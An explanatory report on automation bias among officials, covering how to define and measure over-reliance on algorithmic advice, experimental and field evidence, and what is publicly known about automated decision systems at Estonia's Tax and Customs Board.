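# Automation bias in government tax and healthcare decisions

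## What is automation bias, and what would prove it?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output, or to do nothing because it gave no alert, even when available information shows the computer is wrong. Researchers coined the term in the 1990s while studying pilots in simulated flights, and others have since looked for the bias in control rooms, X-ray reading and public administration.

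Automation bias matters to governments because many officials now decide cases with advice from a computer. A tax administration may use software to give each refund claim a risk score, a number estimating how likely a case is to have some outcome, such as a false claim. In triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, hospitals can similarly use a score for the chance that a patient will die. People often say that staff rely too heavily on these scores, but in Estonian tax processing and Singaporean hospital triage, such claims are more common than measurements of that reliance.

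The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risks that drew on more than 100 experts, similarly defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It reports evidence of the bias in aviation, monitoring tasks and newer AI-assisted work such as medical diagnosis. In one randomised experiment it cites, 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. The size of the effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people must answer for their choices, so a rate measured in a cockpit or an annotation exercise is weak evidence of the rate in a tax office.

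The same survey cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided, some months after AI support was introduced. This loss of skill could make wrong advice harder to spot later, but it differs from automation bias because the clinicians in that comparison had no advice to follow.

### Errors of commission and omission

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on a series of experiments, Linda Skitka distinguishes two mistakes that the bias can produce. One is a commission error, which means acting on wrong automated advice. A tax official makes one when she refuses a refund because the software flagged the claim, although the supplier's invoice in the file proves the expense. A triage nurse makes one when he sends a patient to the resuscitation room because of a high risk score, although the score is based on a mistyped pulse and the bedside monitor shows a normal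 one.

An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The official pays a claim that contains the same invoice twice because no flag appeared. The nurse leaves a grey, sweating patient in the ordinary queue because there was no alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

These errors come from different behaviour. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) uses an older distinction between compliance, which is acting on a warning, and reliance in a narrow sense, which is doing nothing because no warning came. Undue compliance produces commission errors, and undue reliance produces omission errors. An official might examine every flag carefully but never open an unflagged file, and a study of how she handles flags would find nothing wrong.

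### Aversion, selective adherence and justified reliance

People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting algorithmic advice that would have improved the decision. A tax official who once saw the software flag an obviously honest claimant may start dismissing its flags, even though most are correct, and pay out false claims. A nurse who once saw a patient scored wrongly may ignore an accurate score and keep a deteriorating patient waiting. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) attributes aversion to people's lack of control over an algorithm and to its opacity, and notes that people rely on an algorithm less after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake.

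Selective adherence means following algorithmic advice mainly when it matches one's own beliefs or stereotypes. An official might accept flags on claimants with foreign names but check other flags more carefully. A nurse might accept a low urgency score for a patient he already suspects of exaggerating. Because such people accept some advice readily and question the rest, their reliance on it can look moderate when averaged over all cases.

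Reasonable reliance on an automated system is not automation bias, even when it leads to a mistake. Suppose flags for a mismatch with customs records have been right nineteen times in twenty, and nothing in the file contradicts the current one. An official who accepts the flag is justified, even if it turns out to be wrong. A nurse who follows a well-tested score for a patient with vague symptoms and an unremarkable record is also justified, even if the patient collapses an hour later.

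Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give this idea a formal shape. Researchers commonly call reliance appropriate when people follow right advice and reject wrong advice, which judges everyone by hindsight. Guo and colleagues start instead from a rate:

reliance = Pr(final decision matches the AI's advice, given that the AI's advice differs from the person's own judgement)

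They then ask what this rate would be for a rational decision-maker who has the same information and knows how likely each adviser is to be right. A person over-relies when her rate is higher and under-relies when it is lower. The definition is sound but hard to apply, because it requires knowing how often the tool and the official are each right on cases of this kind. An office that has never checked a sample of its unflagged cases doesn't have those figures.

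### Who decides, and who has to explain

Automation bias can occur only when a person makes the decision. In decision support, a system advises that person, who stays in control and bears responsibility for the final choice, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments (Raees and Papangelis, 2026). In a fully automated decision, the system issues the outcome and no person decides the individual case. If tax software refuses a refund and sends the letter on its own, the rule may be unlawful or the data wrong, but no official made a biased decision. The same is true of a hospital kiosk that assigns places in the queue by itself.

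Even when a refusal is fully automated, an official may review it some weeks later if the claimant objects. If the official upholds the refusal without opening the file, that may well be automation bias.

Accountability is a separate matter. It is a decision-maker's duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it, pass judgement and impose consequences. This definition follows Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes a relationship between an actor (an official or agency) and a forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior.

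Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, even if none follow, because it separates being held to account from merely supplying information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries secure redress even though they cannot punish anyone. He also distinguishes accountability from transparency. A tax office that publishes a description of its risk model gives a potential forum information it can use, but nobody has held the office to account until a particular forum examines its conduct.

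Automation bias and accountability can therefore vary independently. An official who follows a wrong flag without thinking is still accountable if a court can make her explain the resulting refusal and then annul it. Conversely, a nurse may weigh a score carefully even though no one at the hospital will ever ask him about it.

### A three-part test

A decision counts as automation bias only if the person making it had the power to decide otherwise, had access at the time to information that contradicted the automated system's output, and followed the output anyway.

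The power to override a tool, meaning to depart from its output, is often a matter of degree. Some systems let staff do it with one click, while others require a written reason or a supervisor's approval. Officials can still override the tool in the stricter systems, but the harder it is to do, the less their failure to do it shows about their judgement.

The word "available" is harder to apply. De-Arteaga and colleagues include information that the person did not notice or consider, so an unread invoice in the file counts, but a letter that arrives a month later does not. It is less clear whether a file counts if the official had only forty seconds to read it. Researchers who count it will blame officials for their employer's staffing, while those who exclude it will find hardly any bias in the busiest offices. Neither choice is neutral, so researchers should state which one they made.

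It is also easy to misjudge whether an official *followed* the output, since they may have reached the same conclusion alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) notes that in experiments, when a person's first judgement already matches the advice, researchers can't tell from the final decision whether the person relied on that advice.

The test is stricter than the wording of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware that they may rely automatically, or too much, on the output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the bias would be hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody can identify the correct, unbiased outcome. This is a bigger problem in triage than in much tax work. Someone can in principle establish whether an invoice is genuine, but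 a risk score for death is a forecast, and if a patient with a 5% risk dies, that does not show the score was wrong.

Real records occasionally come close to meeting the test. In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them choose which calls to investigate. A software fault produced wrong scores for some families, but staff could still open the correct records in another system. They could also depart from the score, though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so when a call was labeled for mandatory investigation. Staff therefore had both the contrary information and the power to decide, and De-Arteaga and colleagues could study what they did.

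Staff often did not follow the wrong score. They investigated 66% of the calls that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it wrongly. When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15 that was too low, they investigated almost 60% of calls, compared with about 30% of other calls with scores in that range. This is good evidence that staff did not follow the scores blindly. It does not give a rate of automation bias, because some of the wrongly labelled families may have needed a visit anyway, and no second group of staff handled the same calls without a score.

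### An invented tax office

Suppose a tax office receives 10,000 refund claims, of which 200 are faulty. A tool flags 160 of the faulty claims and 490 of the 9,800 sound ones. Those 490 are false positives, meaning sound claims that the tool flags.

The tool sounds good: it catches 80% of faulty claims and leaves 95% of sound claims alone. Yet only 160 of its 650 flags are right, about a quarter, because sound claims are so much more numerous that even a small error rate among them produces a lot of flags. In terms of probabilities, the chance that a flagged claim is faulty is

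(0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.25.

People find it hard to work out how likely a positive result is to be correct. Von Felten and colleagues describe a textbook medical example, a breast-screening test that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, yet even physicians mistake the 80% for the answer. Similarly, an official who has heard that a tool "catches 80%" may believe that each flag is 80% likely to be right. She would then follow too many flags because of an arithmetic mistake, which needs a different remedy from inattention.

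Suppose three officials, each with the power to decide, review the flagged claims and never open an unflagged one. The files contain enough information to show that the 490 sound claims are sound. The first official is careful, clearing 70% of the false flags and wrongly refusing the other 147 claims. The second is deferential, accepting 95% of the false flags and wrongly refusing about 466 claims. Both refuse all 160 faulty claims. The third overrides as many flags as the careful official but picks them at random.

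| | Careful | Deferential | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives from the tool | 490 | 490 | 490 |
| Overrides | 343 | about 24 | 343 |
| Sound claims wrongly refused | 147 | about 466 | about 231 |
| Flagged faulty claims wrongly paid | 0 | 0 | about 84 |
| Agreement with the tool, flagged claims | 47% | 96% | 47% |
| Agreement with the tool, all claims | 96.6% | 99.8% | 96.6% |

The number of false positives is the same in every column because it describes the tool. It shows how many chances officials had to make a commission error, but not how many they made. Likewise, a newspaper report that a government system wrongly flagged thousands of people doesn't show how often officials acted on those flags.

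The rate at which officials agree with the tool is no better a measure. Across all 10,000 claims, every official agrees with it more than 96% of the time, because most claims are sound and carry no flag. Agreement on flagged claims distinguishes the careful official from the deferential one, but only because the reader already knows that three quarters of the flags are wrong. If 96% of the flags had been right, an official who agreed with 96% of them could have made no mistakes. Raees and Papangelis found that 8 of their 22 studies reported how often people agreed with the AI, and 8 reported how often people switched to its answer. They argue that neither figure shows whether the reliance was appropriate, because neither accounts for whether the advice was correct.

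Override counts don't show whether people override the right flags, though they seem more promising and officials defending a system like to cite them. An override shows that someone departed from the tool and, if the tool was wrong, corrected it. But the careful official and the random one both override 343 flags, and the random one makes more than twice as many errors. Guo and colleagues separate the loss from relying on the tool too much or too little overall from the loss from failing to tell which advice to follow. A low count is also ambiguous, because it may mean that officials defer to the tool or that the tool is seldom wrong.

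### What a comparison group adds

Even the 466 wrongful refusals are not all due to automation bias, because officials also refuse sound claims without a computer's advice when they misread an invoice or distrust a certain trade. To measure how many refusals the tool caused, an experimenter needs a comparison group that judges the same files without its advice.

If unaided officials would wrongly refuse 49 of the 490 sound claims, the flags account for about 417 of the deferential official's wrongful refusals and 98 of the careful official's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a similar calculation for experiments in which nobody recorded the participants' own first judgement. For each case, it treats the share of the unadvised group who disagreed with the AI as the room for change, then measures how far the advised group moved towards the AI. In the tax office, the room for change is the 441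 sound claims that unaided officials would have accepted. The careful official gave way to wrong flags on 22% of them, and the deferential official on more than 90%.

Another design asks each person for a judgement, shows the advice and then allows a revision. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used this design. Researchers can then observe directly how often people keep a correct first judgement after seeing wrong advice, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* uses as one of its two measures of appropriate reliance. The procedure is less realistic because it makes people think before they see the advice, while an official at work may see the flag before opening the file. Nearly all of these studies also recruited lay people, so applying their rates to professionals would require further evidence.

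Comparing officials who receive a computer's advice with officials who receive none doesn't show whether it matters that the advice comes from a computer. An official who accepts the software's wrong flags might accept the same flags from a colleague. If so, she defers to advice in general, and replacing the software with a human reviewer would not make her defer less. Testing this requires another group that receives identical advice attributed to a human adviser. Some experiments on civil servants have included such a group.

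In Skitka's laboratory study, 80 students monitored simulated flight instruments, half of them with an automated aid. The aided students knew that the aid could err and that the instruments were always accurate. On six occasions the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. This meets the test about as cleanly as possible, because the students could refuse and the contrary information was on the screen. Skitka did not compare these commission errors with the unaided group, who had no directive to obey. Refund decisions allow that comparison, because an official can wrongly refuse a valid claim with or without a tool.

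For omission errors, she did have a comparison between students with and without the aid. Six other events occurred without any prompt from the aid. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had one.

In the tax office, the corresponding cases are the 40 faulty claims that the tool didn't flag. If no official opens them, the office pays all 40, and those that an official would have caught without the tool are its omission errors. It is harder to say whether they also amount to bias. About one in 230 of the 9,350 unflagged claims is faulty, against one in 50 of all claims, so an official with limited hours does well to spend them on the flagged ones. Alberdi and colleagues call this normative reliance: the user has correctly learned that the absence of a prompt usually means nothing is wrong, so she searches less and misses something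 she would have found unaided. They also describe how a tool can cause errors without any reliance on it, because working through false prompts leaves less time and attention for everything else. In their own research on breast screening software, the tool increased some readers' errors on some cases, and this could happen even when readers said they distrusted it.

An unaided comparison group would therefore show how many of the 40 the tool caused officials to miss, but not why. That would take other evidence, such as records of which files officials opened and how long they had for each. The misses also have to be weighed against the tool's benefits. Skitka's aided students made omissions but still responded correctly to more of the 100 events than unaided students, about 89 against 84. A tax office that switched off its tool might catch some of the 40 but miss many of the 160.

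## How often do officials follow wrong algorithmic advice, and why?

Nobody has a reliable overall rate for how often officials follow wrong algorithmic advice. Researchers have run a few experiments with invented cases, done one good field study and conducted some interviews. Most of these studies found less deference than the warnings about automation bias suggest. Those warnings draw heavily on laboratory research into flying.

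### The cockpit experiment

The usual starting point is an experiment with 80 students that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* and that Skitka described at greater length for NASA. Each student sat alone at a computer and used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press one button whenever a simulated aircraft passed certain points on a map and another whenever a gauge entered its red zone. The tracking never paused, so looking at the gauges took attention away from it. The eight flights lasted about eight minutes each and included 100 events in total that required a response.

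In an experiment by Skitka, 39 students with an automated aid followed about four of its six wrong directives on average. One student followed none of them, and nine followed all six. In Skitka's next experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, the average was similar, at 3.25 out of six.

The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that students without the aid outperformed those with it. This is true for the events the aid failed to announce, but not for the session as a whole. Aviation Today, in *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), argued that the disparity should cause alarm about cockpit design, which is a fair comment only on the missed events.

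This task differs greatly from government work. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit. A gauge in the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds whether or not anyone had reacted, whereas an official who doubts a flag can usually reopen the file.

### Three Dutch experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, studied the question using a decision that public bodies make. Participants played members of a Dutch school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. The case resembles that of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithmic score despite a good record. The first two experiments used ordinary citizens, who were realistic decision-makers because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers. The third used civil servants.

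For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. About half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores had proved 95% accurate.

The written evaluations were the warning signal. The three teachers had scores of 4, 6 and 8, and one had a negative evaluation, one a mixed one and one a positive one. The teacher with the 4 never had the negative evaluation, and for many participants she had the positive one. Anyone who dismissed her was therefore following the score even though a colleague had a worse written evaluation.

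In the second and third experiments, some participants saw this teacher with a typical Dutch surname and others saw her with the surname "El Amrani", which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. The table gives the share of participants who dismissed her. The surname columns include only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second experiment and 1,203 in the third.

| Experiment | Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
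|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| Second, March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Third, February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias, which they defined as being more willing to follow an algorithm than to follow human experts giving the same advice. Around four in five citizens dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation, whoever had produced the scores. Across the two citizen samples, 11.1% followed the score when it came from the algorithm and 10.5% when it came from consultants. Given the margin of error, attributing the score to an algorithm could raise the rate to about 15%, so these experiments rule out a large effect but not a modest one. Civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the score when it came from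 an algorithm.

The 11% followed a score despite contrary evidence, but this figure is not the rate of automation bias in the broader sense. One reason is that no group made the decision without scores.

In the first experiment, 11.2% of participants given the algorithm's scores dismissed the remaining teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation, so a similar share of choices may have had nothing to do with the score. Participants also did not know that the score was wrong. If the tool was 95% accurate, following it could have been sensible, and the large majority who overrode it may have shown algorithm aversion.

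Participants also didn't have to look for contrary evidence, because the scores and evaluations appeared side by side in one small table. Another of Skitka's NASA studies suggests that this matters. She asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft with a failing engine, with the computer indicating one engine and the gauges the other. She told them how reliable each source was and varied the figures over 18 choices. On average the students showed no preference for the computer, and they mostly chose the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that students in the flight simulator had followed wrong directives because they failed to check the gauges, not because they saw the readings and discounted them.

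If she is right, the Dutch experiments could detect people who see contrary evidence and still follow the algorithm's advice, but not people who never open the file. In a tax office with long files, people not opening them is probably the bigger problem.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that their result may instead reflect participants' lack of experience with algorithms. Pilots and clinicians work every day with automation that is usually right, whereas only 21% of the citizens who saw an algorithm's scores knew that public bodies used algorithms. Officials might defer more as they gain experience with good tools. This is plausible, but the experiments could not test it because each participant made only one decision.

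### Selective adherence

The second experiment did find selective adherence. Citizens dismissed the low-scoring teacher more often when she had a Moroccan surname (12.3%) than when she did not (8.6%). The evidence is weaker than later citations suggest. The difference is significant on the one-sided test the researchers registered in advance (p = 0.042), but not on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.083). When they left out people who had misread the task, the rates were 9.5% and 7%, and the difference was no longer significant.

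Most of the visible gap also came from people who believed consultants had produced the scores. In that group, the Moroccan surname raised the dismissal rate from 6.2% to 12.9%. Among people with the algorithm's scores, the rate rose from 10.6% to 11.6%. The samples were too small to establish that the two groups really differed. Still, the experiment doesn't support the researchers' expectation that an algorithm would make people more willing to act on a stereotype.

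By contrast, civil servants in the third experiment were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan surname. They answered the survey a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authorities used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. A third of the participants mentioned the affair when asked for an example of a public algorithm.

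Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the affair made civil servants warier of both algorithms and discrimination. One comparison supports the claim about algorithms. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public organisations used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, not a significant difference. The claim about discrimination is harder to establish, because civil servants answering through a government-linked panel may simply have wanted to appear fair. The researchers consider this explanation possible but less likely.

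The third experiment also differed in that its participants were 55 years old on average and mostly men, and all of them saw the low-scoring teacher with the best written evaluation. It therefore doesn't show that civil servants are less prejudiced than citizens, or that a scandal ends selective adherence.

Studies of real decisions differ on whether officials respond to algorithmic advice differently depending on race. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Stevenson's 2018 study of courts in Kentucky, which made risk scores mandatory in pretrial decisions in 2011. Judges there were more likely to accept low scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for Black defendants. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such pattern at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County. After the county introduced its tool, staff investigated more of the highest-risk families for both Black and white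 children, and the increase was slightly larger for white children. Neighbourhood poverty made no apparent difference.

### Police officers, hotline staff and social workers

Officials may also favour advice that fits their professional judgement, as distinct from a stereotype. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three scenarios each, involving a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system recommended one of two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. The researchers knew from earlier interviews which place experienced officers would favour. For the robbery, officers would favour the place near the motorway, because cash-machine robbers tend to escape in fast cars.

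Officers rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.3 when the advice fitted professional judgement and between 4.7 and 5.0 when it didn't. Adding an explanation made no significant difference. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it.

Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers trust only advice that confirms what they already thought. Their figures show a milder effect, since trust in advice that contradicted officers' views was still above the middle of the scale. That advice could not be right or wrong, because there were no real suspects and no correct place to wait. An officer who rejected it might have been correcting a bad system or sticking to a hunch. A group that received no recommendation could have shown how far the advice changed officers' choices, but the researchers left it out of the analysis because it was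 not relevant to their hypotheses.

They also cite Alon-Barkat and Busuioc as showing that decision-makers trust AI more when it fits their stereotypes. That describes the second Dutch experiment but leaves out the third, which studied civil servants.

The Allegheny County study is more informative about errors, because staff made real decisions and some of the scores were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 11,802 hotline reports from before and after the tool was introduced. Staff took notice of the tool, investigating 71% of families whose correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, up from 58% before, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

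Staff were good at catching scores that were too low. Even when the tool had underestimated a high-risk family's score by more than 12 points, they investigated about as often as when the screen showed the mandatory label. These investigations seem to have been justified. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

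For scores that were too high, the researchers found a clear correction only in the top band. The encouraging result therefore mainly concerns omission errors, and it does not show how often staff investigated a family because of an inflated score in the middle of the range.

In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 people in children's services about three tools, one American and two British. Nine described combining the tool's output with their own judgement, which she termed "artificing". Ignoring the tool was the next most common approach, and deferring to it was rare. However, staff at two of the four sites were not yet using the tool in their everyday work, so their answers were hypothetical.

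Interviews are also a poor way to detect automation bias, because someone who fails to check a record usually doesn't know what they missed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found a related problem in simulated flights. When professional pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember cues that they had expected but that had not been there. Snow's interviews are better evidence of how practitioners think they should use a tool than of how often they follow its wrong advice.

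### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not changed these conclusions much. König and Weißmüller (2025) ran an experiment with 300 German civil servants on whether they would delegate counselling citizens to AI. The AI's ability to serve clients well mattered most to them, and efficiency gains mattered less. The experiment tested their willingness to delegate work, but nobody received wrong advice, so it does not show how often officials follow such advice.

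*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how US military cadets at West Point and members of the public responded to wrong advice. Participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9% of trials. The experiment covered only commission errors, and army cadets are a doubtful stand-in for people who decide tax claims. The OECD still describes automation bias and selective adherence as errors that civil servants *may* develop, and calls for more research.

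The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of experiments, may help explain the gap between laboratory students and officials. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and often no knowledge of it. When experts did a task from their own work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. Experts differ from online workers in both knowledge and motivation, so this comparison can't show which of the two protects experts from bias.

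The studies of officials also all used scores or brief recommendations. Their results may not apply when an AI system drafts a fluent, fully reasoned decision, which is a much more persuasive kind of advice. This limitation becomes more important as AI improves.

### Why people follow wrong advice

**Saved effort** is the simplest explanation, and researchers have tested it, though not on officials. In the annotation experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, extra work discouraged corrections, which directly supports this explanation. The German civil servants ranked efficiency below good service, but survey preferences are weak evidence of how people act under time pressure.

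The effort of checking is a separate explanation, because officials have to check before they know there is an error to correct. An official who is willing to fix the errors she finds may still never look for them. In Skitka's engine scenario, students could not miss the contrary reading, but they also no longer had the joystick task and were told exactly how reliable each source was. Any of these changes could have helped, so the scenario supports this explanation only indirectly.

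De-Arteaga and colleagues believe access to the correct records was a key reason for the Allegheny County staff's success, along with time to inspect them and experience of deciding cases before the tool existed. But all the staff had the same access, so the study could not compare different levels of access to test its effect. A direct test would give officials identical cases and vary only the number of clicks needed to reach the document that contradicts the algorithm's advice.

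Researchers have done more to test whether people follow wrong advice because they believe the machine is superior, and the results are mixed. The Dutch experiments changed only the stated source of the scores, and people did not comply more when told the scores came from an algorithm. In Skitka's flight simulator, students who thought the aid made them more accurate did follow more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.59). But they reported this belief afterwards, so relying on the aid may have caused it. On average, the students also underrated the aid, estimating that 82% of its directives were correct when 94% were, so an exaggerated view of the machine can't be the whole explanation.

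Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested beliefs on a larger scale by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI system. How much participants relied on either adviser depended partly on how competent the researchers said it was. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it, while those with a little background relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Nobody has shown that officials behave the same way, but if they do, a short introductory course on AI could leave them more prone to over-reliance than no course at all.

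Workload is a plausible reason that officials follow wrong advice, and its effect has been tested in other settings. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which complex tasks and time pressure seemed to increase over-reliance, and Horowitz and Kahn found that task difficulty made a difference. The Dutch school-board experiments did not vary time pressure. Selten and colleagues acknowledge that officers on duty often have to decide quickly, which an online survey does not reproduce. A tool also may not free staff to check more carefully. In Skitka's study, students with an automated aid found their work just as difficult as students without one, and they tracked a moving target no better.

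There is less evidence about defaults, the outcomes that apply if the official does nothing. Allegheny County's mandatory label made investigation the default for the highest scores, and investigations of families with those scores rose after the county introduced it. But it also introduced the score and the requirement for a supervisor's approval at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the rise.

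Two accidents with the Patriot missile system in 2003 killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Selten and colleagues cite a comparison of similar predictive policing systems, in which German officers had less freedom to depart from the recommendations than Dutch officers. Both examples make it plausible that an organisation's rules can lead staff to defer to automated advice whatever they believe about computers, though neither isolates the effect of a default.

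The last explanation is that officials follow advice to avoid blame. An official who follows a wrong flag can point to the system, but has to answer personally for overriding a correct one. None of these studies tested whether this makes officials comply. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility followed more wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66), but this result has the same weakness as her other questionnaire results. The professional pilots who felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, although the researchers' attempt to impose accountability had no significant effect.

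Fear of blame need not make staff follow the tool, either. In child protection, staff probably most fear leaving a child in danger, which would encourage them to override low scores and comply with high ones. Staff in Allegheny County did roughly that. When Snow described to practitioners a boy whom a tool had rated low-risk, a week after staff had wrongly closed an almost identical case, several said they would treat the boy's case more cautiously than the tool suggested. In a tax office, which advice staff override may depend on whether managers worry more about paying false refunds or about refusing honest claimants.

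## Do Estonian tax officials over-rely on automated outputs?

No public source shows how often officials at the Estonian Tax and Customs Board follow a wrong automated output, so outsiders can't tell whether they over-rely on these outputs. The board collects Estonia's state taxes and customs duties and automates much of that work. Many of its automated decisions can't involve automation bias because no official takes part in them. The bias could occur where software selects cases for officials to examine, but the public knows much less about that work.

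### Decisions without an official

The division of labour between officials and software is clearest for income tax refunds, which the Estonian Tax and Customs Board's *Processing of personal data* describes. A taxpayer files a return online and confirms that the information is correct. A data processing system called FIDEK then checks whether the claim complies with the law. If it does, the system grants the refund and sends the notice without any decision by an official. Paper returns go through the same process after an official types in the figures.

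If the system doesn't accept the claim, an official makes the final decision, and automation bias becomes possible. Suppose the system rejects a deduction for training costs because the school's record is missing, and the taxpayer sends in the receipt. An official who refuses the refund without opening the receipt makes a commission error. When the system wrongly grants a refund, the state loses money, but no official has made an omission error because none was supposed to review the claim.

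The board issues several other kinds of decision automatically. *Estonia* (Nyman-Metcalf, 2026), a survey of the country's law on automated decisions, describes a Ministry of Finance decree that lists them. They include adding firms to the VAT register, removing them from it and repaying excess tax. The board also decides automatically on some requests to pay tax debts in instalments. These decisions carry a notice that a computer produced them, and the recipient can ask for an explanation or challenge the decision.

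These decisions appear to follow fixed rules that programmers wrote in advance and that the system doesn't change as it processes cases. Estonian law doesn't confirm this, because the statutes that allow automatic acts generally don't mention AI or any particular technology, as Nyman-Metcalf points out. But checking whether a claim meets a legal condition doesn't require a system that learns.

A wrong removal from the VAT register could seriously harm a firm. Because the removal is fully automated, automation bias could affect the case only if the firm challenged the decision and an official reviewed it. The board normally has 30 days to resolve a challenge. Studies of automation bias in Estonia's fully automated decisions should therefore examine how officials handle these challenges.

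### Systems that choose what officials check

Companies charge VAT on their sales and deduct the VAT they paid on their purchases. If they paid more than they charged, they can claim the difference back, so a company can use a fake purchase invoice to get money from the state. The most common VAT fraud in Estonia involves fake invoices, according to VATupdate, a news site that summarised the board's figures for 2024.

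Officials can't examine every return, so the board uses software to select some of them. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025) lists a data mining model for detecting VAT refund fraud. Such models use machine learning to find patterns in past cases and estimate which new claims are likely to be false. Officials then investigate the selected claims. They could make a commission error by wrongly treating a selected claim as false, or an omission error by missing fraud in a claim the software didn't select.

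A similar model looks for unpaid labour taxes, mainly on wages that employers pay in cash without declaring them. The University of Antwerp, in a summary based on sources up to 2022, attributes the model to the Estonian company MindTitan. Unlike the rules it was meant to replace, the model updates itself using historical data and the entries officials make when auditing companies. According to the National Audit Office, however, the model works in combination with the existing rules. The board may have kept the old rules after all, or the earlier sources may have described a plan.

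Over-reliance is hard to measure because the model learns from auditors' entries. Suppose the model wrongly flags a small building firm, and the auditor, trusting the flag, records that the firm underpaid its workers. The model may then learn from this mistake and flag more firms like it. Its measured accuracy would also rise, because the auditor's entry is used to judge whether the flag was right. There is no public evidence that this has happened in Estonia, but the design creates the risk, and the board could only rule it out by having someone independently check a sample of the audits.

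The board uses network models to find connections between companies and people. *Current AI applications by Estonian tax authorities and use case scenarios* (Künnapas, Maslionkina and colleagues, 2025) lists these models among the board's three main uses of AI. A fixed rule and a company register are enough to find that two firms have the same director. Machine learning can help with the harder task of estimating which of thousands of connections resemble past fraud. Either way, an official has to decide what a connection means. An accountant who serves forty small firms will be linked to all of them, and if one firm is fraudulent, an official could wrongly treat the other thirty-nine as part of a scheme.

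Customs officers have another machine-learning tool, which classifies X-ray images to detect contraband. It would be the easiest of the board's systems to study, because officers can open a package and find out within minutes whether the software was right, whereas establishing that a VAT claim is false may take months.

### Systems for taxpayers and firms

Künnapas and colleagues also describe language models that help taxpayers find information. The tax board is one of about ten public bodies that use Bürokratt, a government chatbot whose answers depend heavily on how well each organisation trains it. The people who rely on these machine-learning systems are usually taxpayers, who decide what to put in their returns.

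Staff can also use generative AI, for instance to draft text. The board requires employees to check the facts, decide whether to accept the suggestions and take responsibility for using them, but this rule doesn't show how thoroughly they check.

The last system is the tax behaviour ratings, which show a company how its tax affairs compare with those of others. A company that chooses to look sees two ratings, each on a colour scale from green to red. One covers whether the company meets its obligations on time and how its wages compare with average Estonian wages for similar jobs. The other covers possible inconsistencies in its declared data. The ratings are based on information such as unpaid taxes, past offences and the background of managing directors.

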